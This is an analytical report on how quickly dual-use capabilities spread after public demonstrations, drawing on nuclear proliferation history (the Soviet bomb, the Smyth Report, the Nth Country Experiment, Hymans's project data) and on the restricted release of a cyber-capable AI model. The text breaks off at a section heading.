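# How Fast Dual-Use Autonomy Spreads After a Public Demonstration

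## What is being measured, and when does the clock start?

Dual-use autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person steering it, when that ability can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A program that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or help a thief break in. When a government, company or armed group shows in public that such a machine works, others learn that it is possible, and some try to get one too. This report is about how long they take.

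The answer matters most to whoever must decide whether to publish the result. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it. Anthropic said the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare, as the software developer Willison (2026) reported that day. It gave access to roughly 50 partner organisations instead. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June those partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The company expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months.

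The case for holding the model back depends heavily on that forecast. Publishing a dangerous result creates an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, but withholding the result helps only while others lack it. If Anthropic had expected rivals to catch up in two weeks, restricting access would have given defenders almost no benefit, whereas an expected ten-year lead would have left them ample time to repair their software. A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a capability before everyone else. The publisher controls when it opens, but it closes once any rival reaches the same capability and releases it.

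### Autonomy, demonstration, diffusion

Two kinds of autonomous system matter here: weapons that find and strike targets, and software agents that complete long tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, without a person choosing the individual steps. Both can be autonomous to different degrees. *Double or Nothing* (Montgomery, 2020), a University of Maryland working paper on how dual-use technologies spread, lists four functions that a weapon can perform on its own: moving, navigating, picking a target and firing. Militaries have accepted machines that do three of these, but Montgomery expected them to resist machines that do all four. Analysts who disagree about whether autonomous weapons have spread may therefore just be counting different functions.

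Montgomery uses "dual-use" to mean civilian technology that can also serve a military. The wider sense, technology useful for both peaceful and harmful ends, fits this subject better because criminals buy it too. Under either definition, the technology is hard to contain because it has civilian uses. A government can classify a warhead design and restrict who works on it, but it has a much harder time controlling image-recognition software that any company can buy.

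A public demonstration is the first event that shows outsiders a capability works. It might be a test, a battle, a product launch or a paper with convincing results, and picking the date takes judgement. Anthropic's announcement in April showed that the company believed in its model, but the flaws its partners found over the following weeks were much better evidence of its capability. The clock starts sooner for outsiders who find out earlier through spies or leaks.

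Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who first had it to others. Montgomery points out that usually only a piece of an invention spreads, such as a component or a blueprint, and the recipient has to supply the rest. That piece rarely includes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and documents do not convey.

### Months or decades

A follower first learns that the capability works. It reaches acquisition when it first has a working version, whether it made, bought, copied or stole one. It reaches fielding when it can use the capability routinely and at scale. The capability may eventually become common, with many actors holding it. A lag is the time between one actor having a capability and another having it, and the number means little unless we know which two events it connects.

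Germany's V-1 flying bomb, an early relative of the cruise missile, shows how much the choice matters. The V-1 used a compass, gyroscopes and a timer to hold a preset course, but its crew chose the target. The United States used wreckage to build a copy, the JB-2, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Republic/Ford JB-2 Loon (V-1 Buzz Bomb)* gives most of the dates below.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
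|---|---|---|
| Germany first launches V-1s at England, June 1944 | First test flight of the American copy, October 1944 | 4 months |
| Same | Factories begin deliveries, January 1945 | 7 months |
| Same | American forces use the copy in combat | Never |
| Same | About 75 countries hold cruise missiles, 2005 | 61 years |
| A crashed test V-1 turns up on the Danish island of Bornholm, August 1942 | First test flight of the American copy, October 1944 | 26 months |

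Every row is a defensible answer to "how long did the V-1 take to spread?" The four-month figure is short partly because the United States had a vast wartime industry and actual V-1s to measure. Its engineers found it harder to launch the bomb well than to copy it, and the war ended before anyone fired the American copy, the JB-2, at an enemy. The last row starts the clock when a photograph and a sketch of the weapon reached Britain, nearly two years before the public knew about it.

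The 61-year figure also needs care, because the count of 75 behind it includes anti-ship missiles that share little with the V-1 beyond its principle. That count comes from Feickert's *Cruise Missile Proliferation* (2005), a briefing for the US Congress. The 61 years are also an upper bound, since the total may have reached 75 before 2005. The Strategy Bridge's *Threat Under the Radar* (2021) still put the number at "more than 70", so either the spread had levelled off or nobody had made a new count.

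AI forecasters face the same ambiguity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably changes economies or security. The gaps between demonstration, deployment and widespread use vary enormously. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the sector first adopted electric power, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, but medical systems that diagnose as accurately as people do in research settings often need three to five more years for approval, integration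 and training.

The stage to watch depends on the harm. Sarma and colleagues advise tying safety measures to what systems can do, since a dangerous capability can have consequences well before wide deployment. A criminal gang needs only one working intrusion agent, but an army that wants autonomous drones to change a war needs a great many of them and people trained to use them, so in that case fielding matters most. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which summarises a book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, argues that an adopter needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training and operations. The statistical support for that theory is disputed. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, found that it disappeared once they corrected problems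 in the research design. They objected to Horowitz's use of suicide terrorism as a case, but they agree that organisational difficulties have slowed the spread of drone warfare.

Similar figures can also measure different things. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures how long open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, take to match the scores of the best closed ones. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months runs from 2 June 2026, when the company made it, until many other companies have an equivalent model, released or not. Counted from the model's announcement in April, that is roughly 8 to 14 months. Neither figure measures the time until attackers use such models routinely.

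A short lag does not mean that the follower has caught up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models what happens as a given amount of computing power yields more performance. In its model, the biggest spender reaches a capability first, and by the time a moderate spender reaches it, the biggest spender has moved well beyond it. The follower is always behind the frontier models, the most capable at a given date. That may reassure a general who cares about the balance of forces, but it is much less reassuring for a hospital with unpatched software, which last year's model can still break into.

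### Buy, beg, steal or copy

Montgomery identifies four ways inventions pass between states. A state can buy on the open or black market, as Libya did when the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear engineer A.Q. Khan ordered centrifuge casings for it from a Malaysian supplier. It can beg, meaning it gets direct help from another government, as Israel did when hundreds of French employees worked on its plutonium project. It can steal through espionage, which now largely means stealing files over networks. Or it can copy, which for Montgomery means seeing a demonstration and learning only that the thing is possible. After the United States showed its F-117 stealth aircraft in the Persian Gulf war, Russia and China invested heavily in stealth and in sensors to defeat it.

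Two more routes matter for autonomy. An actor can develop the capability unaided, as France did with its nuclear weapons, though Montgomery largely sets this route aside because nothing passes between states. An actor can also assemble the capability from parts on sale. Montgomery describes military autonomy as a bundle of artificial intelligence, sensors, communications and mobility, and civilian firms drive much of the progress in those fields, so a buyer can purchase all the ingredients without anyone selling a weapon. AI models add further routes. A developer can give the capability away by publishing a model's parameters. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, falls somewhere between copying and stealing, depending on whether the stronger model's owner permits it.

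Montgomery's cases suggest that the speed of acquisition depends less on the route than on what the recipient does with what it gets. Libya, supplied by Khan's network, hardly got past uncrating a few parts. China had data from cyber espionage, direct assistance from Russia and Israel, foreign investment and sample aircraft to take apart, yet as of 2020 its counterpart to the American F-22 fighter still had poorer stealth, engines and avionics. Whether China had acquired the F-22's capability depends on how good a copy must be, which a stated lag should also specify. Outside help may not even shorten the lag. The Soviet Union assisted China's nuclear programme and steered it from plutonium towards enriched uranium, but Montgomery cites an analysis suggesting that China could have tested a plutonium bomb of its own at around the same time.

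A short lag is also weak evidence that the demonstration led to a rival's result, because rivals often start work before the demonstration. Two teams that draw on the same earlier research can reach the same result months apart without either learning from the other.

### Who is missing from the record

Averaging how long each actor took to get a capability leaves out the actors who never tried. Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany all explored nuclear weapons but went no further, which Montgomery attributes largely to the lack of a clear motive. An average over the states that did build them describes only determined states, and treating it as the time until a typical country has the bomb leads to expecting far too much spread. Grouping uninterested states with those that tried and failed makes the technology look harder than it is, since Sweden's lack of nuclear weapons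 is very weak evidence that Swedish engineers couldn't have built one.

Unfinished attempts distort the average more directly. Suppose five groups start work on the same day. One succeeds after two years, another after four, and the other three are still trying at year ten. The two successes average three years, but the average for all five would be a little over seven even if the other three succeeded the next day. If they never succeed, an average for the whole group hardly makes sense. Nuclear history has many unfinished attempts. One dataset that Montgomery uses records at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002. Of the twelve recipients, China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Libya, Iraq and Egypt never properly adopted the technology, and the other five adopted it but did not build a bomb.

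This bias is strongest just after a demonstration, when people most want an estimate. After one year, every completed lag is a year or less, however slow the eventual spread, because only quick followers have had time to finish. Secrecy has the opposite effect, making spread look slower than it is, because an actor who succeeds and tells no one enters the record late or not at all.

The standard fix is to stop averaging the successes and ask what share of the actors who still lack the capability get it in a given year, a figure called the hazard rate. A group that has tried for ten years and failed now counts as ten years without an acquisition. The rate may rise as parts get cheaper or a new supplier appears, and it may fall once the most motivated and capable followers have succeeded and mainly the poor and the uninterested remain. It also depends heavily on who counts as a possible follower,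 since two acquisitions are a high rate among ten capable states and a low one among all the world's governments.

The simplest model treats acquisitions as independent events that occur at a given rate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) makes this assumption for tractability but acknowledges that real decisions to build nuclear weapons are not independent. One state's bomb frightens its neighbours, and a single smuggling network can serve several customers within a few years. When acquisitions cluster like this, a rate estimated from a quiet decade will be far too low for a busy one.

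## How much does it help rivals to learn that something can be done?

Acquisitions cluster when many actors start work at about the same time. A public demonstration can cause this because every potential follower hears the news at once. How much the news helps each one depends on what was holding it back. A government that has good engineers but doubted the technology was feasible gains a lot, while one that has no engineers or is already building gains little.

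### From news to money

The first thing rivals learn from a demonstration is that the goal is achievable. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls this "a single bit of information", but he counts it among the most important secrets of the American wartime project. Beforehand, nobody could say whether a bomb would take years or decades, or roughly what it would cost. Between May 1939 and February 1940, physicists' estimates of the uranium needed for one bomb fell by a factor of more than ten thousand. Ord compares a government's position to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything, because a government could spend a fortune, fall short of the unknown cost, and get nothing.

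The outsider often also learns roughly which route worked. The United States simultaneously funded several ways of making material for an atomic bomb because it could not tell which would succeed, and one of its two kinds of bomb cost about three times as much as the other. An outsider who knows the results can choose one route and pay only for that.

News of a demonstration also helps a project's supporters argue for funding. Suppose a government would value a working capability at $5 billion, and a serious attempt costs $2 billion whether or not it succeeds. The attempt is worth funding only if its chance of success exceeds 40 per cent. Advisers estimate a 25 per cent chance that anyone could do it for that money and, if it can be done, a 60 per cent chance that their own engineers would manage it. The overall chance is therefore 15 per cent and the expected return is $0.75 billion, so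 the government declines. Then a rival shows a working version. The first estimate rises to nearly 100 per cent, the overall chance to nearly 60 per cent, and the expected return to nearly $3 billion. The government now funds the attempt, although its engineers are no better than before.

| Government | Chance that anyone can do it, before | Chance that its own engineers can, if so | Overall chance, before and after | Decision at a 40 per cent threshold |
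|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able but doubtful | 25% | 60% | 15%, then 60% | Starts after the demonstration |
| Able and convinced | 80% | 60% | 48%, then 60% | Had already started |
| Short of engineers | 25% | 20% | 5%, then 20% | Declines both times |

Only the doubtful government changes its mind. The one that is short of engineers might too, if the demonstration also shows which technical approach works. If that cut the cost of an attempt to $0.8 billion, the threshold would fall to 16 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify trying. Fear has a similar effect, because a government that feels threatened by its rival's new weapon will value having one more highly. If that value rose from $5 billion to $12 billion, the threshold would drop to about 17 per cent.

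A demonstration speeds up the work itself only by helping followers avoid some dead ends and raise more money. So it probably has a large effect on how many actors start and a smaller one on how long each takes.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

The Soviet bomb project was small before August 1945, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 by Ord's count. After Hiroshima, the Soviet government made it an all-out national priority. "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons", a 1995 article by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, gives this as a leading case of the demonstration effect. In their account, the German and Soviet governments doubted until 1945 that a bomb was feasible enough to justify American levels of spending.

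They also credit the threat from the West, and the Soviet case doesn't let us separate the effect of that threat from the effect of knowing a bomb was possible. Stalin learned from Hiroshima both that the bomb worked and that his main rival had it, so his estimate of the odds of building one and the value he put on having one must have risen at the same time.

France is a clearer case. Many people there believed after the war that only a superpower could build a bomb, and Hiroshima fit that belief because the United States was a superpower. Britain's test in October 1952 did not threaten France, but it undermined the belief, and in 1954 the French government committed itself to building a weapon. In terms of the worked example, the French already accepted that a bomb could be built but still doubted that they could build one, and only a comparable country's success reduced that second doubt.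 Other motives could easily have contributed in the two years between the test and the decision, so the evidence better supports the British test as one influence than as the sole cause. MacKenzie and Spinardi think China's 1964 test had the same effect on developing countries, though they name no programme that began because of it.

The United States went well beyond showing that the atomic bomb worked. On 12 August 1945, three days after bombing Nagasaki, it published an account of how it had made the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, had commissioned the account from the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Ord explains that Groves expected his scientists to scatter and talk, and wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what would get them prosecuted.

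Groves kept the details secret but released the outline, including which methods of making bomb material had worked and roughly how. He thought people could easily piece that much together from newspapers. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, some critics at the time thought the outline was the more important part to protect, because anyone who followed it would find the details along the way. Smyth may also have misled readers through his choice of emphasis. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* points out that he wrote almost entirely about the physicists, when the physics was the relatively simple part. A foreign reader could have concluded that the job was easier than it was, which would have encouraged attempts without making them faster.

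Ord thinks the Smyth Report was of relatively little use to the Soviets, who already knew much of it from spies and used it mainly as confirmation. MacKenzie and Spinardi think it was more useful, because the report and the stolen material together gave Soviet managers the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. The two views are compatible, because a government wants confirmation before it commits to one approach.

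The often-told story that removing a sentence from the report drew Soviet attention to it may be wrong. The sentence described a problem that had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors. It appeared in the first printing but was removed from the edition that Princeton University Press issued in September. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, yet their version includes the sentence word for word. Ord infers that Soviet readers compared the two printings and that the deletion itself alerted them. But a reader of Wellerstein's blog later found the sentence in the 1945 British edition, which the translators could also have used.

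### What the spies added

Soviet intelligence collected about 10,000 typewritten pages, by one Soviet estimate that Ord cites. The most valuable item was a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet programme run from months to about two years. The historian David Holloway puts it at "months or even years" (Carnegie Corporation 1995), and Ord gives the usual range as one to two years. The upper figure comes from the historian Richard Rhodes, who argues that the main gain was learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when Smyth published the same fact. So on Rhodes's account, much of what the spies provided was early notice of something the American government later announced.

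The two Soviet physicists best placed to judge disagreed about how much espionage had helped. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, wrote to a senior official that it let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases". Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, said that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work, and that his own team had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Khariton may have wanted to protect the reputation of Soviet science. But they could both be right, since it's much easier for a director to learn from a stolen document which line of research to drop than for a workshop to learn from one how to make a part.

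Raw material may have mattered about as much as secrets. The Soviets seized uranium in defeated Germany, and Kurchatov estimated that this let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier. The record of espionage is also still incomplete. In 2019 two historians identified a fourth Soviet spy inside the American project, a man named Seborer, but they were still waiting for government files on exactly what work he had done (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

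Ord concludes that even an AI developer with security as tight as that of Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to leak within roughly two months to two years. The AI developer's position is probably worse than that of Los Alamos, because a thief with a trained model needs only computers to run it, while a thief with a bomb design still has to build the bomb.

### The American forecast

American officials badly wanted to know when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, and almost all of them predicted too late a date. Historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts.

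| Forecaster | Date | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years |
| General Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if in complete secrecy |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years |
| The physicist Arthur Compton | 1948 | At least 4 years, perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |
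| What happened | | 29 August 1949 |

The Soviet test came about ten months before the earliest date in the CIA's forecast and nearly four years before its probable date, though the agency had made the forecast less than a year earlier. People sometimes remember the forecast as 1953 at the earliest, which makes it look worse than it was.

Forecasters with the most access to secret information tended to do worst. Groves knew, as most of the others did not, that the United States and its partners had cornered 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also knew from experience that building the factories was harder than the physics. Gordin thinks Groves was right about both, because getting uranium and building up industry slowed the Soviets most. Groves had told the House in October 1945 that whether it took 5 or 20 years to build a bomb depended entirely on how "all-out" the effort was,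 but he then underestimated how far Stalin would go. Stalin could starve the civilian economy, strip factories out of Central and Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia without having to worry about unrest.

None of the forecasters explicitly allowed for espionage, and they usually did not say whether they were forecasting a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. That vagueness let people repeat "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949 without feeling they had been wrong.

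Bethe and Seitz's forecast for the Soviet Union was right to within about two years. Their article also considered France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland, and for those countries five years was far too short. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and the other three never did. The physicists had estimated how quickly a capable country could build a bomb if it tried hard.

### The Nth Country Experiment

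Soviet designers had both the public news and the stolen files, so their record can't show how far an outsider could get on public information alone. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, the second American centre for designing nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out. The name refers to the worry that an unknown number of further countries would get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, has released the surviving documents.

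Livermore gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics and knew nothing about weapons design. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. They had to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might give away an answer. When the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and experienced bomb designers worked out the result and sent it back, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). This was valuable help, because a real Nth country would have had to build and run the tests itself.

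Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of labour. By December 1966 Dobson and Selden had a draft report describing a plutonium bomb in enough detail for a machine shop to work from. The bomb was too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. They could have finished sooner with a uranium bomb, but chose plutonium partly because it was the more interesting problem. They assumed that their imaginary country already had the factories, which they estimated would cost about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year to run.

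The participants recognized that they had two advantages over the wartime scientists. They had two decades of published research to draw on, and as Dobson put it, "we knew it could work". The experiment does not show how much each advantage helped, because Livermore never ran a second team that lacked one of them.

Nautilus concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a bomb. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks this conclusion is unjustified. Censors have blacked out almost everything in the report that would show whether the design was any good. In the fragments that remain, two Livermore reviewers note that their own, better computer programs disagreed with the young physicists' figures, and that confidence in the predicted explosive power "is unwarranted". Weapon designers get that confidence from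 test explosions, which calculation could not replace in 1964. The most favourable evidence Wellerstein had was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that a senior designer, James Frank, had told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang" on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein's own hunch was that it would have yielded a few kilotons, if anything. Designing a bomb on paper is also a small part of building one.

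The records that the National Security Archive released in 2025 weaken one of these points. In his introduction to the classified briefings, Frank told officials that the team's success and its use of only unclassified sources were not secret. A State Department notice also called the design workable. So people other than the designers did think it would work, although the figures behind that opinion are still secret. But the same briefing suggests that published information is not enough. Frank mocked the post-war belief that the secret of the bomb could travel to another country "on a few pieces of paper", and said that most technical people found knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. He also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since Livermore's three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

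### Why the copies still took years

MacKenzie and Spinardi generalize Frank's point. Anyone can copy a document, but a newcomer has to pick up tacit knowledge from experienced colleagues or relearn it by trial and error. If that knowledge matters, followers will find the job hard even with excellent documents, but if it doesn't, a country with the materials and good drawings should finish quickly.

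The leaders of the Manhattan Project badly underestimated the work involved. In 1942 the first plan for Los Alamos had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from extra work that the laboratory took on, but much of it came from engineering problems that the physicists had assumed would be simple.

The Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. Khariton's Soviet team decided that the safest course was to reproduce the bomb from Fuchs's description, and it needed four years from receiving the documents, slightly longer than the original project. An official questioned why Khariton needed as many as 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they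 wrote a manual from memory, but Britain still took five years and had to give up on an exact copy. In 1944 the British planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 staff, and by the start of 1952 it had over 5,000.

There is less evidence from later cases, but it supports the same conclusion. American officials say that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master part of it. Iraq bought specialised equipment from Western companies and collected the open literature thoroughly, yet had no bomb in 1991 after some fifteen years of trying. Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 explains some of the delay, but MacKenzie and Spinardi put more weight on a shortage of skilled people.

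This evidence has a large gap, which the article acknowledges. Nearly every follower had to both produce its own uranium or plutonium and design a weapon, and producing the material usually cost far more. The Soviet Union's four years therefore cover both tasks, and nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Countries also differed in money and urgency. For these reasons, the article doesn't estimate how long a bomb takes to design.

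Livermore may be the best case for separating the difficulty of designing a bomb from the difficulty of getting the material. When the laboratory opened in September 1952, it was well funded and could draw on the national stock of bomb material and read the Los Alamos files, although relations between the two laboratories were poor and few of its staff had designed a weapon. Its first two tests failed, the third disappointed, and it did not have a success until March 1955, two and a half years after opening. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Livermore had deliberately chosen a more ambitious approach instead of copying Los Alamos, but its slow start still suggests that design is hard even with money, documents and material.

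Some of the record is evidence against the tacit-knowledge argument. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, the first test of every foreign nuclear weapons programme succeeded, which would be surprising if the craft were so hard to recover from documents and experiment. Part of their case also rests on interviews with American designers, who said that a newcomer needed five years to become useful. Many of these designers had a motive to say so, because they were resisting a ban on nuclear testing, although colleagues who favoured the ban did not dispute the point. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept, in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude weapon reasonably quickly.

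The demonstration effect and tacit knowledge mostly explain different parts of the lag. The news from Hiroshima helps explain why the Soviet government began an all-out effort in 1945, and the British test helps explain why France committed itself in 1954. Tacit knowledge, such as how to cast the metal, could not be learned from either event. It helps explain why Soviet designers needed years even with the drawings, and why Britain needed thousands of staff even with people who had worked on the Manhattan Project. The Nth Country Experiment covered only design on paper, where public knowledge helps most, and left out the workshops and factories where the followers spent most of their money and time.

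Countries that followed the United States in building a hydrogen bomb already had much of the necessary skill, because they had built atomic bombs. They also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which American designers had seriously doubted. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen test, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. France took eight, although it also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible and had its own experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters less for this step than for building a first atomic bomb. Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible probably helped as well, but four or five cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

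## How long did nuclear weapons take to spread, and why did it slow down?

Only a few countries have built a hydrogen bomb, and all of them already had the atomic bomb. Many more have tried to build an atomic bomb. The later projects took longer and failed more often, even though published knowledge and suitable equipment became steadily more available.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans lists 17 countries whose leaders launched a dedicated project to get the bomb. He measures successful projects from the decision to launch them until the first successful test, or until the first usable weapon if the country did not test one. He measures failed projects from the same starting point until the country gave up. The last column of the table instead counts from the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

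| Country | Project began | Years to a bomb | Years until it gave up | Years from August 1945 to its first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | – | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 | – | 7 |
| France | 1954 | 6 | – | 15 |
| China | 1955 | 9 | – | 19 |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | – | 28 |
| India | 1964 | 10 | – | 29 |
| Libya | 1970 | – | 33 | – |
| South Korea | 1970 | – | 8 | – |
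| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | – | 45 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | – | 34 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | – | 13 | – |
| Brazil | 1978 | – | 12 | – |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | – | 64 |
| Iraq | 1982 | – | 9 | – |
| Iran | 1985 | Undecided after 26 | – | – |
| Syria | 2001 | – | 6 | – |

Some of these entries are debatable. Hymans treats North Korea's 2006 test as a failure and counts the time to its 2009 test instead. He leaves out Argentina, which other lists include, because he found that it never had a weapons project. He also leaves out countries that only explored the idea, such as Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan. He acknowledges that all such lists are unreliable, but says the others show the same trend.

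All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote. Those three took 5, 18 and 29 years, an average of about 17, but three cases are too few to make that average reliable. The fall in the success rate is better evidence of a slowdown. If the ten successes had been scattered at random among the 17 projects, the chance that the first seven would all succeed would have been about 1 in 160.

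The hazard rate for countries with a project under way also fell. The seven early projects ran for a combined 53 years and all produced a bomb, a rate of about 13 per cent a year. The ten later projects ran for a combined 159 years and three produced a bomb, a rate of about 2 per cent a year.

### The wait before the start

Britain and France each took six years to get the bomb after their governments decided to build one. Britain began in 1946 and France in 1954, so France took more than twice as long as Britain counting from Hiroshima. India got the bomb 29 years after Hiroshima because it started 19 years after and then took 10 years to build it.

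The nine countries that followed the United States got the bomb an average of 27 years after Hiroshima. They took about 16 years to launch a project and about 11 more to build a bomb. The time since 1945 therefore mostly reflects how long governments took to want a bomb badly enough. The time from a project's launch depends more on how well they built one, so it is the better measure of whether the bomb became easier to build. It also shows that the slowdown was not just the result of later countries starting later.

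Every government learned about Hiroshima at about the same time, but the projects on the list began over a span of more than 50 years, so the demonstration alone cannot explain when each country started. Later demonstrations seem to have had even less effect. In his 2013 essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans points out that people expected the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests to set off a wave of new projects, but that by 2013 fewer states than ever were engaged in suspicious nuclear work.

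Yugoslavia is the clearest case of a later test leading to a new project. After India's test in 1974, President Tito ordered his generals to do the same, according to *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of Hymans's book. Yugoslavia never produced a bomb. Tito had sent many young scientists to train in the West, and thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers moved there for good, including several founders of the nuclear programme.

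### Forecasts that came too early

The American officials who tried to predict the first Soviet bomb mostly guessed too late, but later forecasters expected nuclear weapons to spread faster than they did. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that within 10 or 15 years even fairly unindustrialised countries would not find it difficult to make nuclear bombs. Of the five projects on Hymans's list that began after 1976, only North Korea's succeeded, and it took 29 years. In 1982 Schelling suggested that an organisation other than a government might acquire a few nuclear weapons in the 1980s, or failing that in the 1990s, but there is no sign that any did.

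Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American nuclear establishment, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised country with enough talent, money and determination could have a bomb in "less than three years". They gave Germany, Taiwan and Brazil as examples. Brazil had already tried for 12 years and given up, and no country on the list has built a bomb that quickly. The record can't fully refute their claim, though, because it covered only determined governments and Germany has not tried since the Second World War. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, estimated that becoming a nuclear power would cost a hundred million dollars. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and produced no highly enriched uranium, the kind a bomb needs.

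Time's *Atoms at Retail*, an early article about a new way of enriching uranium, warned that "everybody" might soon have a bomb, and named Mao, Castro and Nasser. Of the three, only Mao got one. The magazine also quoted Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, who made the narrower and probably correct claim that the ability to make bomb material was now within reach of many nations.

Like Bethe and Seitz before them, these forecasters generally estimated what a country could do if it tried. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, a book chapter on how fast governments could build a bomb if they chose to, finds that political scientists often neglect technical factors and that technical studies often neglect politics.

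### Treaties, inspectors and bombing raids

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, just when the success rate fell. Nearly every state has joined it. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body. Hymans thinks the treaty is useful but doubts that it caused most of the slowdown. Inspections were weak until the early 1990s, by which time projects had been failing for two decades. Both the IAEA and Western intelligence agencies missed the scale of Iraq's project until the Gulf War of 1991.

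The dates in the table support him. The first four projects took less than five years on average, while China, Israel and India averaged more than eleven. Those three all began before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have started the slowdown.

But a treaty can slow a project even if inspectors never find it, because a government that has to hide its work cannot recruit openly or buy equipment in the normal way. The treaty may also have deterred the countries most likely to succeed. Hymans doesn't fully address this, because he focuses on why the countries that tried did so badly and sets aside why others didn't try. If Sweden and Switzerland had launched full projects in the 1970s, they would probably have done better than Libya, and the success rate for later projects would have been higher.

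Inspections improved after Iraq. The IAEA gained wider powers in states that consented to them, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* counts four clear cases of secret efforts that came to light from 1991 onwards, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Only one project on Hymans's list, Syria's, began after 1985. This could be because better inspections deterred governments from starting or because fewer of them wanted a bomb.

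Military attack explains even less of the slowdown. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia and Brazil all gave up their weapons programmes without anyone bombing their nuclear sites. Attacks have had mixed results. Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor appears to have ended that programme, because Syria depended on North Korean help and could not rebuild alone. But Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's unfinished reactor seems to have backfired. Hymans says that the reactor posed no real threat of a bomb and that the attack prompted the secret weapons project, which Iraqi scientists joined with enthusiasm.

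Diplomatic pressure has worked best on countries that relied on the United States for protection, such as South Korea and Taiwan. It has had much less effect on Pakistan and Iran.

### The centrifuge, which small teams built quickly

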